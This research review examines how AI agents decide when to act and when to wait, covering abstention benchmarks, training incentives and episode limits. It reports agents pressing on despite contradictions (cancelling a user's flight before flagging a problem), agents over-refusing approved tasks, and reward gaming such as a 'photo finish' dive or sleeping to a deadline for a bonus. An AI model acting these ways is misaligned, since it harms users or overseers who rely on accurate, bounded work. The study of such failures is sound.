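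| Reason not to act | When the agent can see it | Example | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | At the start | Send "the patient's record", without saying which patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous request | At the start | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
| Contradictory demands | At the start | Leave from Paris on the day of arriving there | 33% |
| High stakes, no justification | At the start | Post the user's salary to the whole company | 36% |
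| Tools that can't do the job | At the start | Send a Slack message with only email tools | 67% |
| Failure of an essential tool | During the run | The third of four steps always returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | During the run | The user says 2 pm, the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
| Newly discovered danger | During the run | Files in a temporary folder carry the label "do not delete" | 55% |

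The kind of problem mattered more than when it appeared. The average is 45% for the five reasons visible at the start and 46% for the three that appear during the run, even though those three require the agent to change course after it has started. The agents were fairly good at noticing that a tool was missing or broken, but bad at noticing that two pieces of information contradicted each other.

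In 74% of the failures in the last three scenarios, the agent went ahead even though the reason to stop had already appeared in a tool's output. Some agents also acted before checking. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions were contradictory. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user with no flight.

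### Telling caution from good judgement

No model passed 60% of the pairs. The table gives results for some of them.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both halves right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 65% | 59% | 2.06 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 79% | 59% | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 61% | 53% | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 68% | 49% | 1.37 | 0.13 |
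| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 44% | 40% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% | 43% | 37% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 45% | 33% | 0.99 | 0.54 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well somebody can tell two situations apart from how readily they give one answer. Let H be the share of should-abstain tasks in which the agent abstains, and F the share of should-act tasks in which it abstains. Then

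d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means that the agent leans towards acting. For example, an agent that abstains in 84% of the cases where it should and 16% of the cases where it shouldn't has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. One with rates of 69% and 7% also has a d′ of about 2, but its c is 0.5. It can tell the cases apart equally well, and needs more persuading before it stops.

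People tend to use "action bias" for two different problems, difficulty telling when to act from when to wait and a general lean towards acting. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tell the cases apart about equally well, but GPT-5.5 leans clearly towards acting and Opus 4.7 hardly leans at all. A prompt that encourages caution might help GPT-5.5, but it would do less for GPT-4o, whose main problem is that it can't tell the cases apart. In FixedBench, giving agents permission to change nothing shifted their lean but didn't help them recognise half-fixed code.

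The harness can also change the result. When Liu and colleagues moved Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's harness to an open-source one called OpenClaw, its rate of correct abstention rose from 79% to 92%, while its rate of correct action fell from 76% to about 70%. The same switch hardly changed GPT-5.5's rates. A test result therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and a developer who changes the harness should run the test again.

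The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026, so the percentages may not hold for later ones. Among the models tested, newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining, so a newer model that completes more tasks may not be better at abstaining.

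### One marshmallow now or two later

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) offers the agent a reward for waiting, which the previous two benchmarks do not. It uses a version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment. In the original, published in 1972, children could have a small treat immediately or a better one if they waited.

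In the new version, the agent receives a message with the number of minutes that have passed and must reply either "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait". Eating earns one point and ends the run. An agent that waits until the end, through about twenty decisions, earns two points. The researchers varied whether agents could see what others had chosen, and whether asking themselves questions before deciding was required or optional. They also gave most of the agents a character, such as a child who craves sweets or an adult who is neutral about them. All 19,200 runs used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

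About 76% of the agents waited to the end. Another 12.5% ate at the first opportunity, which was more than half of all the agents that ate. The researchers used survival analysis to estimate the odds that an agent that had waited so far would eat in the next minute. Those odds were 66 times higher for agents playing a child than for agents playing an adult. They were 42% higher when the agent had to question itself, although the researchers had expected self-questioning to lower them. Seeing other agents' choices also raised the odds, but the effect on the final outcome was small, with 75.4% of those agents waiting to the end compared with 76.3% of agents on their own.

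With twenty steps to go, two points later are worth more than one point now only if the agent's discount factor is above about 0.966, so an agent with a factor of 0.95 should eat immediately. An agent that starts by waiting should keep waiting, because the reward gets closer with each step. A constant discount factor can therefore explain the agents that ate at once but not the 12% or so that waited first and ate later. Those agents may have been inconsistent, or may have been playing a character whose willpower runs out.

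The experiment probably doesn't measure patience. A language model was almost certainly trained on many descriptions of the famous marshmallow study, including its conclusion that waiting is admirable and that small children find it hard. An agent told to play a child who craves sweets is following its instructions when it eats the marshmallow. When the researchers removed the age and the craving from the prompt, nearly every agent waited to the end. This could be patience, memory of the study, or simply recognition that two marshmallows are more than one.

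A better version of the marshmallow test would keep the rewards but change the story, for example to a machine that pays more if the agent leaves it running. It would also include cases where waiting is wrong, such as when the second marshmallow often fails to arrive. An agent that always waits gets the highest possible score on the existing version but would do badly in these cases.

### Why agents act too soon

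Gloaguen and colleagues think training is the cause. Developers improve coding agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change to the code, so the agents get little practice at recognizing when no change is needed. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. A direct test would train one copy of a model on tasks that always require a change and another on a mixture, and compare how often the two abstain. Liu and colleagues offer some indirect support. The lean towards acting rose from 0.49 in DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.76 in V4 Pro, while discrimination hardly changed. This is what one would expect if training had rewarded action, but other changes between the two models could have had the same effect.

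In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use "compliance bias" to mean the incentive to proceed when proceeding isn't justified, and they find it at three stages. During training, human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task. Benchmarks then reward completion. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked it, and an agent that spends extra turns checking may hit the step limit and score nothing. In a review of web benchmarks they cite, an agent that declined a task got the same zero as one that leaked a user's credit card details. Finally, companies judge their products by completion rates and the number of turns, so an agent that asks a necessary question looks worse.

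These descriptions of scoring rules are easy to verify, and they show that an agent trained to maximise such scores would learn to proceed rather than wait. To find out how much of the behaviour of today's models comes from these rules, researchers would have to change the rewards and train the models again.

The paper's experiment uses 144 scenarios involving staff records and servers. In 120 of them, the agent lacked something it needed, such as a detail or the user's approval. In the other 24, it had everything and should have gone ahead. With no safety instructions, seven models held back in 51 to 80% of the first group. But Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 29% of the tasks in the second group, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 25%. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian treat this as an opposite form of compliance bias, which stretches the term, because excessive caution is hard to explain by an incentive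 to proceed.

The instructions also make the results hard to interpret. The baseline prompt, which had no safety instructions, told the agents to proceed efficiently and "Do not delay." That wording may have caused some of the failures to hold back, since one added sentence in FixedBench reduced GPT-5.4 mini's correct abstentions by 24 percentage points. When the prompt instead gave mild advice to be careful, GPT-4o avoided 83% of risky actions, up from 53%, but completed only one of the 24 approved tasks, down from 19. The best results came from software outside the model that checked each action before it ran.

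The explanation with the best experimental support is that agents misjudge what counts as success. FixedBench tested the same agents on the same tasks with and without permission to change nothing. The permission made a large difference to what they did, even though it hardly affected how often Sonnet 4.6 noticed that the bug was gone. This doesn't explain why the agents assume that success requires a change, though training is the obvious candidate.

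A model can also fail to act on what it knows in simpler tasks. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used the model's internal activity to estimate what it believed about its position and which positions it preferred, then measured how much worse its chosen move was than the best move given those beliefs and preferences. This gap fell by about 43% after the model reasoned. In three examples, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the way but still chose to walk into it.

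The same study may help explain why extra reasoning did so little in FixedBench. The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. If coding agents also settle on an action early, more reasoning would mostly add text after the decision. But FixedBench used different models and much harder tasks, so this is only a possibility.

Other explanations are specific to time, and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines several of them in one statistical model of an agent's choices. An agent may give less weight to later consequences, fail to consider them, choose erratically, or tend to repeat its last action. Any of these could make an agent check a restart every two seconds, but the remedies differ. Shortening the delay should help an agent that discounts the future heavily. An agent that repeats itself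 would benefit little from a shorter delay, but it might poll less if the harness removed its previous checks from the context.

### What a test of waiting has to add

In AgentAbstain, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. The code in FixedBench doesn't change by itself either, and a "minute" in the marshmallow experiment is just another message. An agent can therefore do well on all three without knowing how long things take.

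Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's scenarios come closer to testing whether an agent acts too soon. In one of them, the user asks the agent to restart a server, and the agent must confirm that the server is running before it reports success. But in the version with external checks, the software does the polling, up to five times at half-second intervals. A 45-second restart would still be "pending" when the polling stopped. The scenario is a useful test of whether the agent verifies its work, but it doesn't test whether the agent can wait.

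A test of waiting needs a process that continues while the agent does nothing, and a correct action that changes over time. The paired design would work well here. Suppose two database restarts both show "pending". One will finish after 52 seconds, and the other has crashed and will never finish. The agent passes if it leaves the first alone until it finishes and steps in on the second within two minutes. An agent that always restarts or always waits would fail one of the two cases.

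But an agent that always waited 80 seconds before acting would pass both. The tester therefore has to include processes of very different lengths, such as a 45-second restart and a 20-minute data transfer, so that no single timer works for all of them. The agent also needs a fair way to estimate how long each should take, perhaps from a log of earlier runs. SentinelBench, a set of monitoring tasks, includes some in which nothing happens.

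The tester must also decide what the right action was at each moment. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a suitable method for agents that use tools, which is to return to the same state, try every available action, and compare the results. For the database, the tester could copy the simulated cluster at 30 seconds, then restart again in one copy and wait another 25 seconds in the other. The tester must repeat this many times with different hidden outcomes, because waiting at 30 seconds is the right decision even in the occasional run where the restart has already crashed. A test that judged each run by its result would penalise the agent for bad luck. The paper also warns that predictions can be accurate overall and still rank two actions wrongly when the difference between them is small, so it would be sensible to leave out cases close to the break-even point, where either choice is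 defensible.

Scoring also needs to change, because silence is normal during a wait. AgentAbstain counts silent inaction as a failure, since the user learns nothing from it, and this happened in about 18% of the runs where the agent should have abstained. A test of waiting should instead score whether the agent comes back and whether its final report is true. The tester should also record when the agent first intervened, how often it checked, and how long it took to notice that the process had finished. The score that She and colleagues use covers the last two but doesn't penalize a needless second restart, so the tester would have to count those separately.

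The harness should provide a wait action and a generous step limit. Without them, an agent may poll because it has no alternative, or give up because it has run out of steps. The prompt mattered a lot in FixedBench, so the tester should also compare at least two prompts, including a neutral one and one that says waiting is acceptable. If the second prompt stops the agent from acting too soon, and the agent still responds to crashed restarts, the developer may not need to retrain the model.

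Each task should also be run several times. When Liu and colleagues ran their benchmark three times, GPT-5.5 gave inconsistent results on 16% of the tasks where it should have abstained, and Kimi K2.5 on 37%, although their overall scores varied by only about three points. A single run can give a fair average over hundreds of tasks, but it is weak evidence of whether an agent will reliably leave a particular database alone.

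## Setting episode length so that patience can pay

Developers usually train and test agents in episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. This could reward frantic activity, because a patient agent may run out of steps before waiting brings a benefit. Simple arithmetic shows that this is a real problem for some tasks. Results from experiments on language-model agents are more mixed. Agents mainly learn to quit early under short limits and can learn to wander under long ones.

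### How a short limit makes activity pay

Suppose an agent manages a slow process. If it leaves the process alone, it receives 100 points at step 50 and can then earn 1 point per step by acting. If it acts from the start, it earns 1 point per step but forfeits the 100 points.

| Step limit | Active throughout | Waits first |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 49 | 49 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 110 |

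With a limit of 40 steps, interfering earns the highest score, so better training would only make the agent interfere more reliably. At any limit of 50 steps or more, waiting scores 50 points higher than interfering.

Removing the episode limit may not help, because a discount factor can have the same effect. Over the first 50 steps, a discount factor of 0.95 makes activity worth 18.5 and the delayed 100 worth only 7.7. With a factor of 0.99, activity is worth 39.5 and waiting is worth 60.5. The two are equal at about 0.976. As a rough guide, a discount factor γ gives most of the weight to the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 20 steps for 0.95 and 100 for 0.99.

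Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result for agents that learn from recorded episodes cut into short pieces. In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses between a greedy action that gives a reward of 1 and a patient one that gives none. A single greedy choice leads to a large penalty at the end of the episode, after the part that the learner sees. With 40 choices and a penalty of 100, the greedy policy appears to score 40 but actually scores −60, while the patient policy scores 0. More data would not help, because the pieces would still leave out the penalty.

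### Agents that can't see the clock

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of time limit that software often treats alike. Some are part of the task, such as a maintenance window that closes at six in the morning. Others are imposed only during training, so that frequent restarts show the agent a greater variety of situations, even though the real job continues past the limit.

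If a time limit is part of the task, the best action can depend on how much time is left. An agent that can't see the remaining time gets the same input at moments that call for different actions, so it learns a compromise between them. Pardo and colleagues built three small tasks to demonstrate this problem.

In the Last Moment problem, the agent starts in state A and can stay there for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. It can never leave B, and it loses a point for every further step there. In a ten-step episode, an agent that jumps immediately scores −8. The best policy is to stay for nine steps and jump on the tenth, which scores 1. An agent that can't tell the tenth step from the first can't learn this, so its best policy is never to jump.

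In the Two-Goal Gridworld, the agent starts in a random cell of a grid, with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and another worth 20 in the opposite corner. The agent loses a point for each move and none for standing still, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that is given the number of steps remaining heads for the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stands still. An agent without this information always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time.

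This futile activity occurs because the agent estimates the value of a cell partly from the value of the next one. During training, the high values near the goals spread to cells from which the agent can't reach a goal. The formula in the paper gives a value of about 12 points to a cell four moves from the larger goal, but an agent that sets out for that goal from there will lose 3 points and never arrive.

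The third task, the Queue of Cars, puts the agent in a slow line of traffic, nine places from its exit. The safe action is to stay in the queue, which moves the car forward half the time. The dangerous action is to overtake, which moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit. These probabilities give two simple policies the following chances of success.

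| Policy | 12 steps allowed | 30 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay in the queue | 7% | 99% |
| Always overtake | 34% | 35% |

A patient policy almost always succeeds in 30-step episodes but almost always fails in 12-step ones, where a reckless policy does better. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to use it, along with its position, to choose the better action. Agents without a clock settled on fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves, which varied with the random numbers used in training.

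Pardo and colleagues also tested standard robot simulations, including Hopper, a single leg that earns points for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. When the agent knew that its episode would end after 300 steps, it hopped along normally and then threw itself forward just before the end. It fell, but the episode ended before the fall could reduce its score. The researchers call this a "photo finish". An agent that repairs servers could similarly learn to force a risky restart on its last step, because any damage would appear only after scoring.

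Time limits can also teach an agent to stay in place. With discounting removed, a Hopper agent that had no clock learned to stand still and collect its bonus for staying upright. The Last Moment agent without a clock stayed in A for the whole episode. Neither agent was waiting for anything, so a developer who sees an agent become less active under a time limit can't assume that it has learned patience.

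### Two remedies and when to use them

Both remedies in the study concern a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given state. After each step, the learner moves its estimate for the old state towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus its estimate for the new state. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. The remedies differ in what they do when an episode reaches its limit.

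The first remedy, time-awareness, adds the number of remaining steps to the agent's input. Writing r for the reward, γ for the discount factor and V for the value estimate, the rule is

target = r, if the episode has ended for any reason

target = r + γ × V(new state, steps left − 1), otherwise

The value of a state can now fall as the deadline approaches, so the agent can wait early in an episode and act late. Across 19 simulated robot tasks, time-awareness significantly improved the performance and stability of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents without a clock often kept up at first and then stopped improving. As they became more skilled, they survived until the time limit more often, so more of their episodes ended for a reason they couldn't observe.

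The second remedy, partial-episode bootstrapping, is for limits that exist only in training:

target = r, if the task itself has ended

target = r + γ × V(new state), otherwise, including at the step limit

In the opening example, suppose the agent has left the process alone for 40 steps when the episode reaches its time limit. Standard software sets the last target to 0, so waiting looks worthless. With partial-episode bootstrapping and a discount factor of 0.99, the target is the value of a process that will yield a reward of 100 in ten steps, or about 90.

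But the agent still has to learn that value from experience. If every episode runs from step 0 to step 40, the agent never sees the reward of 100, and bootstrapping only passes on an uninformed guess. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting state. A developer could start some database episodes halfway through a restart, so that the agent sees restarts finish even though each episode is short.

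With good estimates, the method can teach behaviour that lasts far longer than any training episode. A Hopper agent trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Another agent was trained to push a cube to a target in 50-step episodes, which were usually long enough to reach one target. In 1,000-step tests, it reached many more targets than an agent trained without the correction. In the gridworld, the corrected agent always headed for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy when there is no deadline.

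The developer has to choose a remedy based on whether the time limit is a real part of the task. A robot that is told about an artificial limit learns to dive at the end of the episode, while an agent trained by bootstrapping past a real deadline learns to keep waiting for rewards that will never arrive.

Later work offers two alternatives. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, keep the simulation running beyond an artificial limit until the remaining rewards are too heavily discounted to matter:

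extra steps = ln(tolerated error × (1 − γ) ÷ largest reward) ÷ ln γ

With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 per step and a tolerated error of 1, this takes about 459 extra steps. The method doesn't depend on an existing estimate, so it would reveal the 100 points in the opening example, but it makes training episodes much longer.

*Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes learning a separate value function for each number of steps ahead. The value over 50 steps uses the estimate for 49 steps, which uses the one for 48, and so on down to zero steps, where the value is exactly 0. This keeps learning stable and also lets the agent infer when a reward will arrive. If leaving the process alone is worth 0 over 49 steps and 100 over 50, the reward must come at step 50. However, computation and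 storage grow with the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

### Steps and seconds

All of these examples count time in steps, and in most of them waiting uses one step at a time. This is natural for a simulated robot, which must do something at every tick, but a software agent can often make one action last much longer.

An agent waiting 40 minutes for a data transfer takes 240 steps if it checks every ten seconds, but only one if it sleeps the whole time. A limit of 50 steps would stop the agent that keeps checking after about eight minutes and leave the one that sleeps with 49 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 100 at the end is worth about 9 to the agent that keeps checking and 99 to the one that sleeps.

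A step limit therefore discourages waiting only if waiting takes many steps. If an agent has no way to sleep, or its harness caps each sleep at a few seconds, the limit pushes it to act or give up. If a single action can cover the whole wait, the limit favours waiting over polling. Choosing how long that action should last is a separate training problem.

But if an episode's length is measured only in steps, sleeping for a day uses up no more of it than sleeping for a minute. Jobs with real deadlines also need a limit in clock time. Pardo and colleagues suggest using real time instead of steps for robots, and the same makes sense for an agent that manages servers.

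Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, studied clock limits for language-model agents. When tools are much slower than the model, the number of actions an agent can take is roughly

actions ≈ time allowed ÷ time per tool call

An agent with ten minutes and tools that take 50 seconds gets about twelve actions, so it should choose each one carefully. With instant tools, a small, fast model can make up for weaker judgement by trying more things. One experiment tested this by adding delays to actions in four text adventure games. In *Detective*, with no delay and between 50 and 120 seconds to play, a model with 8 billion parameters scored higher than models with 14 and 32 billion. When each action took about 50 seconds, the largest model did best in all four games.

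Existing models were poor at keeping to a time limit. In one test, models could check a timer and had three-quarters of the time they normally needed. GPT-5.1 checked the timer on only 8% of problems from a mathematics benchmark and finished only 34% on time. Ma and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to manage its time. It checked the timer on every problem and finished 52 to 56% on time across three benchmarks, compared with 30 to 48% for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size.

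The training reward could encourage an agent to wait longer than a task requires. A correct answer earns a bonus that rises with the share of the time used, from zero at the start to its maximum at the deadline. This encourages a model to think harder when it has time to spare. But an agent that restarts a database could earn the full bonus by sleeping until the deadline, even if the database was ready long before.

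### What short and long limits teach language models

Several research groups have trained the same language model under different step limits, which they usually call turn limits. In the clearest experiment, the models with the shortest limits were the least hyperactive, which suggests that short limits don't simply reward frantic activity.

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained Gemma 3 12B to carry out tasks on websites, such as finding a recipe with enough good reviews. They first compared training limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, then tested every agent with a limit of 30 steps.

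The agent trained with five steps learned quickly, but its performance then declined. In tests, it often stopped too soon, with plenty of steps left. The agent trained with 20 steps learned slowly and at first learned to favor going back and trying random links. It later recovered and did better than the others on complicated websites.

The training method helps explain both results, because it keeps only the successful episodes and teaches the model to imitate every action in them. With a limit of five, only short episodes can succeed, so the model learns to finish quickly. With a limit of 20, an agent may click six useless links before it finds the right page, and the model is then trained to imitate those six clicks too.

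The researchers therefore began with a limit of 10 and raised it to 20 and then 30. The table compares this schedule with fixed limits on WebArena and on WebVoyager, which uses real websites.

| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, training with a fixed limit of 30 steps was worse than no training. The agent began exploring aimlessly and took more and more steps. With the rising limit, episodes first became shorter, then longer again as the agent learned when exploring was worthwhile. A slower schedule, which raised the limit by one step in each round of training, scored 29.5% on a small WebArena test, compared with 32.25% for the faster one.

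*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in agents that answer questions by searching for information. Early in training, the agent with a ten-turn limit did better than the one with a five-turn limit, but its performance then collapsed. The five-turn agent learned steadily but reached a ceiling. Raising the limit during training avoided both problems and increased a 7-billion-parameter model's final score from 34% to 38.25%.

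The best turn limit for training can fall within a narrow range. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) trains agents to query databases whose structure they have to discover. Raising the training limit from 8 turns to 10 improved accuracy substantially, but at 12 the agents began taking many more turns and accuracy fell sharply. The best result, 64.93%, came from an agent trained with a limit of 10 turns and tested with a limit of 15.

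These results are evidence against giving an agent as many steps as possible. But long limits probably did harm because credit assignment gets harder as the number of actions grows. An agent that restarts a database, sleeps once and checks once has taken only three actions, however long the restart lasts. A wait action could therefore let a developer give an agent a long time without giving it many steps.

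### Training without a value function

Partial-episode bootstrapping needs an estimate of the reward that would have come after the limit. Many methods for training language models can't supply one because they have no value function. A popular example is GRPO, which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

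Suppose a group of eight attempts includes four correct answers, two wrong ones, and two that reached the limit before answering. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, the average reward is 0.5. GRPO discourages the unfinished attempts as much as the wrong ones, even though either unfinished attempt might have succeeded with more time.

Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Mini-o3* while training a model to find small details in large images by zooming in repeatedly. To save time, they limited training attempts to six turns, and at first more than 20% of attempts reached that limit. The model learned to answer too early, and only about 1% of its correct answers in testing took eight turns or more.

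Their remedy, over-turn masking, multiplies the learning signal from each attempt by 1 if it finished and by 0 if it didn't:

masked signal = finished (1 or 0) × (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

In the group of eight, the wrong answers still count against the model, but the unfinished attempts no longer do. With masking, about 14% of correct answers took eight turns or more. Although the model trained with only six turns, its accuracy kept improving as the test limit rose from 4 to 32. *Video-o3* (2026) uses the same formula for questions about long videos. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) uses a variant for research agents, in which unfinished attempts receive a negative reward. These attempts lower the average against which the method compares finished ones, but they don't update the model directly.

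Masking removes an unfair penalty but doesn't supply the missing reward. An agent that polls the 45-second restart every two seconds reaches a 20-step limit before the restart finishes, so every patient attempt is cut off and the model learns nothing from it. A good value function could have supplied the missing signal by predicting that waiting would work.

*AdaTurn* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out a second weakness, which is that a model trained with masking never learns what to do when it runs out of turns. With only four turns, Mini-o3 often requested another view of the image when it should have answered, and its accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 48.0% to 26.5%.

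AdaTurn gives the model its turn limit at the start and varies that limit during training. If the model calls another tool on its last turn, the software cancels the call, prompts the model for its best answer, and scores that answer. Accuracy on the hardest questions was 39.0% with four turns and 48.1% with 32. The 32-turn result is almost the same as Mini-o3's, so improving accuracy under short limits didn't reduce it under long ones.

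A forced final answer could also help an agent that is still waiting when the episode ends. If a restart is still running at that point, the correct answer is that it is still running. But the scorer has to accept this answer, or the agent will learn to guess that the restart succeeded.

Time-awareness is easy to add to methods without a value function, because the developer can put the number of remaining steps in the prompt. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this together with varied turn limits. Its method, BudgetMix, picks a random training limit between 10% and 100% of the full turn limit and shows the model how many turns it has left. All attempts in a group have the same limit, so GRPO doesn't compare attempts that had different numbers of turns available.

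The experiments covered two small models, three training algorithms and four kinds of task. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO to write and revise code with a full limit of ten turns. Each figure is the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training | Quarter of the limit | Half | Three-quarters | Full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 51.6% | 54.6% | 56.8% |
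| Full limit only | 31.5% | 54.5% | 60.8% | 66.5% |
| Varied limits | 45.5% | 59.8% | 64.6% | 66.8% |

Training with only the full limit made the model worse than an untrained one when the limit was short. Training with varied limits removed this weakness without reducing performance at the full limit. Across all the models, tasks and algorithms, BudgetMix added an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the limit and a little over one point at the full limit. Every model could see its remaining turns during the tests, so showing the number was not enough without training under different limits.

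BudgetMix gives unfinished attempts a reward of zero, the same penalty that made Lai and colleagues' model answer too early. The penalty probably does less harm here because the model can see the limit, so it can learn to act quickly when it has three turns and more slowly when it has ten.

The same study found a possible disadvantage of generous limits. Ordinary training with the full limit mainly taught a small model to recover from errors. Zhu and colleagues placed the original and trained versions of the model in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of those in a simple grid game, but in 67.3% and 65.7% when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand.

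Recovering from errors is valuable when mistakes are easy to undo, but an agent that can always try again has little reason to get its first action right. The researchers warn about irreversible actions in finance and databases. A longer episode limit lets the agent wait, but it also gives the agent more room to act first and fix the damage later. Lowering the score for each needless restart discourages this.

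### Choosing a limit for slow work

A developer can check whether a limit matters by counting how many episodes reach it. *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a planning test, allows 20 turns, but models used about five or six on average. Only GPT-5 reached the limit, in one of 307 cases, so raising it would change almost nothing.

In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, raising the limit from 5 to 10 tool calls prevented many failures. Raising it to 15 made little further difference, because the remaining failures had other causes, such as misusing evidence. The developer of a waiting task could test several limits in the same way and stop raising the limit when success levels off.

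Average episode length can be misleading. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) varied the limit from 50 to 300 steps on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. Successful searches hardly became longer, while most failed ones continued to whatever the limit was. Higher limits let the agent solve some harder problems, but most of the growth in the average came from failures, so it is better to look at successful and failed episodes separately. A generous limit also won't help an agent that gives up well before reaching it, as some do in SentinelBench's monitoring tasks.

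For slow tasks, the developer should set separate limits on time and steps. The time limit has to cover the longest wait that could still succeed, plus time to repair a failure. If a database restart has probably failed once three minutes have passed, a ten-minute limit would leave time for a second attempt. The step limit should cover a sensible number of actions and checks, perhaps 20. This works only if a single wait action can last a minute or more. If the agent has to poll every two seconds, it needs 300 steps to cover ten minutes.

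No study has yet isolated the effect of a step limit on waiting. The web agents that Shen and colleagues trained could click, type, scroll, go back, search or stop, but not wait. The other experiments with turn limits used tasks such as searching, coding and examining images, in which waiting would not help. They show that limits change when agents stop and how much they explore, but not whether a short limit makes an agent restart a database that it should have left alone.

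A direct test would train copies of one model on slow restarts, with episodes limited to either 20 or 300 steps. Half the copies would have a sleep action that uses one step, and the others could only poll. If short limits discourage patience because polling uses up steps, the copies that can only poll should restart too early or give up more often with 20 steps than with 300. The limit should make little difference for the copies that can sleep.

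## Giving the agent a way to wait and a sense of how long

A developer can let an agent wait by giving it a sleep tool, having the harness delay its reply to the agent, letting the agent check repeatedly, giving it a tool that watches for a condition, or restarting it when something happens. These designs differ in how late the agent reacts, what it can miss, and how many tokens it uses. With a sleep tool, the agent needs to know roughly how long the job will take.

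### Five designs

Suppose an agent starts a data transfer that takes about 40 minutes.

With a blocking call, the harness returns nothing until the transfer ends. The model uses no tokens while it waits and gets the result as soon as the transfer finishes. But it can't do anything else in the meantime, and if the transfer hangs, the agent hangs too. Harnesses therefore usually put a time limit on each call, and a 40-minute transfer may exceed it.

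With polling, the harness returns immediately and the agent keeps checking. An agent that checks every P seconds notices the end of the transfer P/2 seconds late on average. It can also miss brief events. An agent that checks once a minute misses a 15-second dip in a share price three times out of four.

A timed sleep needs only one check if the agent chooses the right length. If the sleep is too short, the agent has to check again, and if it is too long, the agent reacts late. The agent also can't respond to anything that happens while it sleeps.

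An agent can wait for an event by calling a tool with a description of the event and a maximum waiting time. The tool monitors for the event and returns control to the agent when the event happens or the time runs out. The agent therefore depends on the tool to detect the event.

With event-based wake-up, the agent ends its turn, and the harness starts it again when the transfer sends a signal that it has finished. This uses almost no resources during the wait, but if the server crashes, the signal may never come. The agent could also miss the signal if the transfer finishes after the agent's last check but before it signs up for the signal. To avoid this, the agent should sign up first, then check once whether the transfer has already finished. It should also set a timer in case the signal gets lost.

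| Design | Model use during the wait | Reaction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking call | None | Immediate | The call times out or hangs |
| Polling | Every check | Half an interval late on average | Brief events fall between checks |
| Timed sleep | One check per sleep | Depends on the estimate | The estimate is badly wrong |
| Waiting for a condition | Only when something changes | Depends on how often the software looks | The software misses the event |
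| Wake-up by an event | None | Almost immediate | The signal never arrives |

If the agent has to poll and has no idea when the job will end, a simple formula gives a sensible interval. Let T be the length of the job, c the cost of one check and w the cost of each second of delay. Then

total cost = c × T ÷ P + w × P ÷ 2

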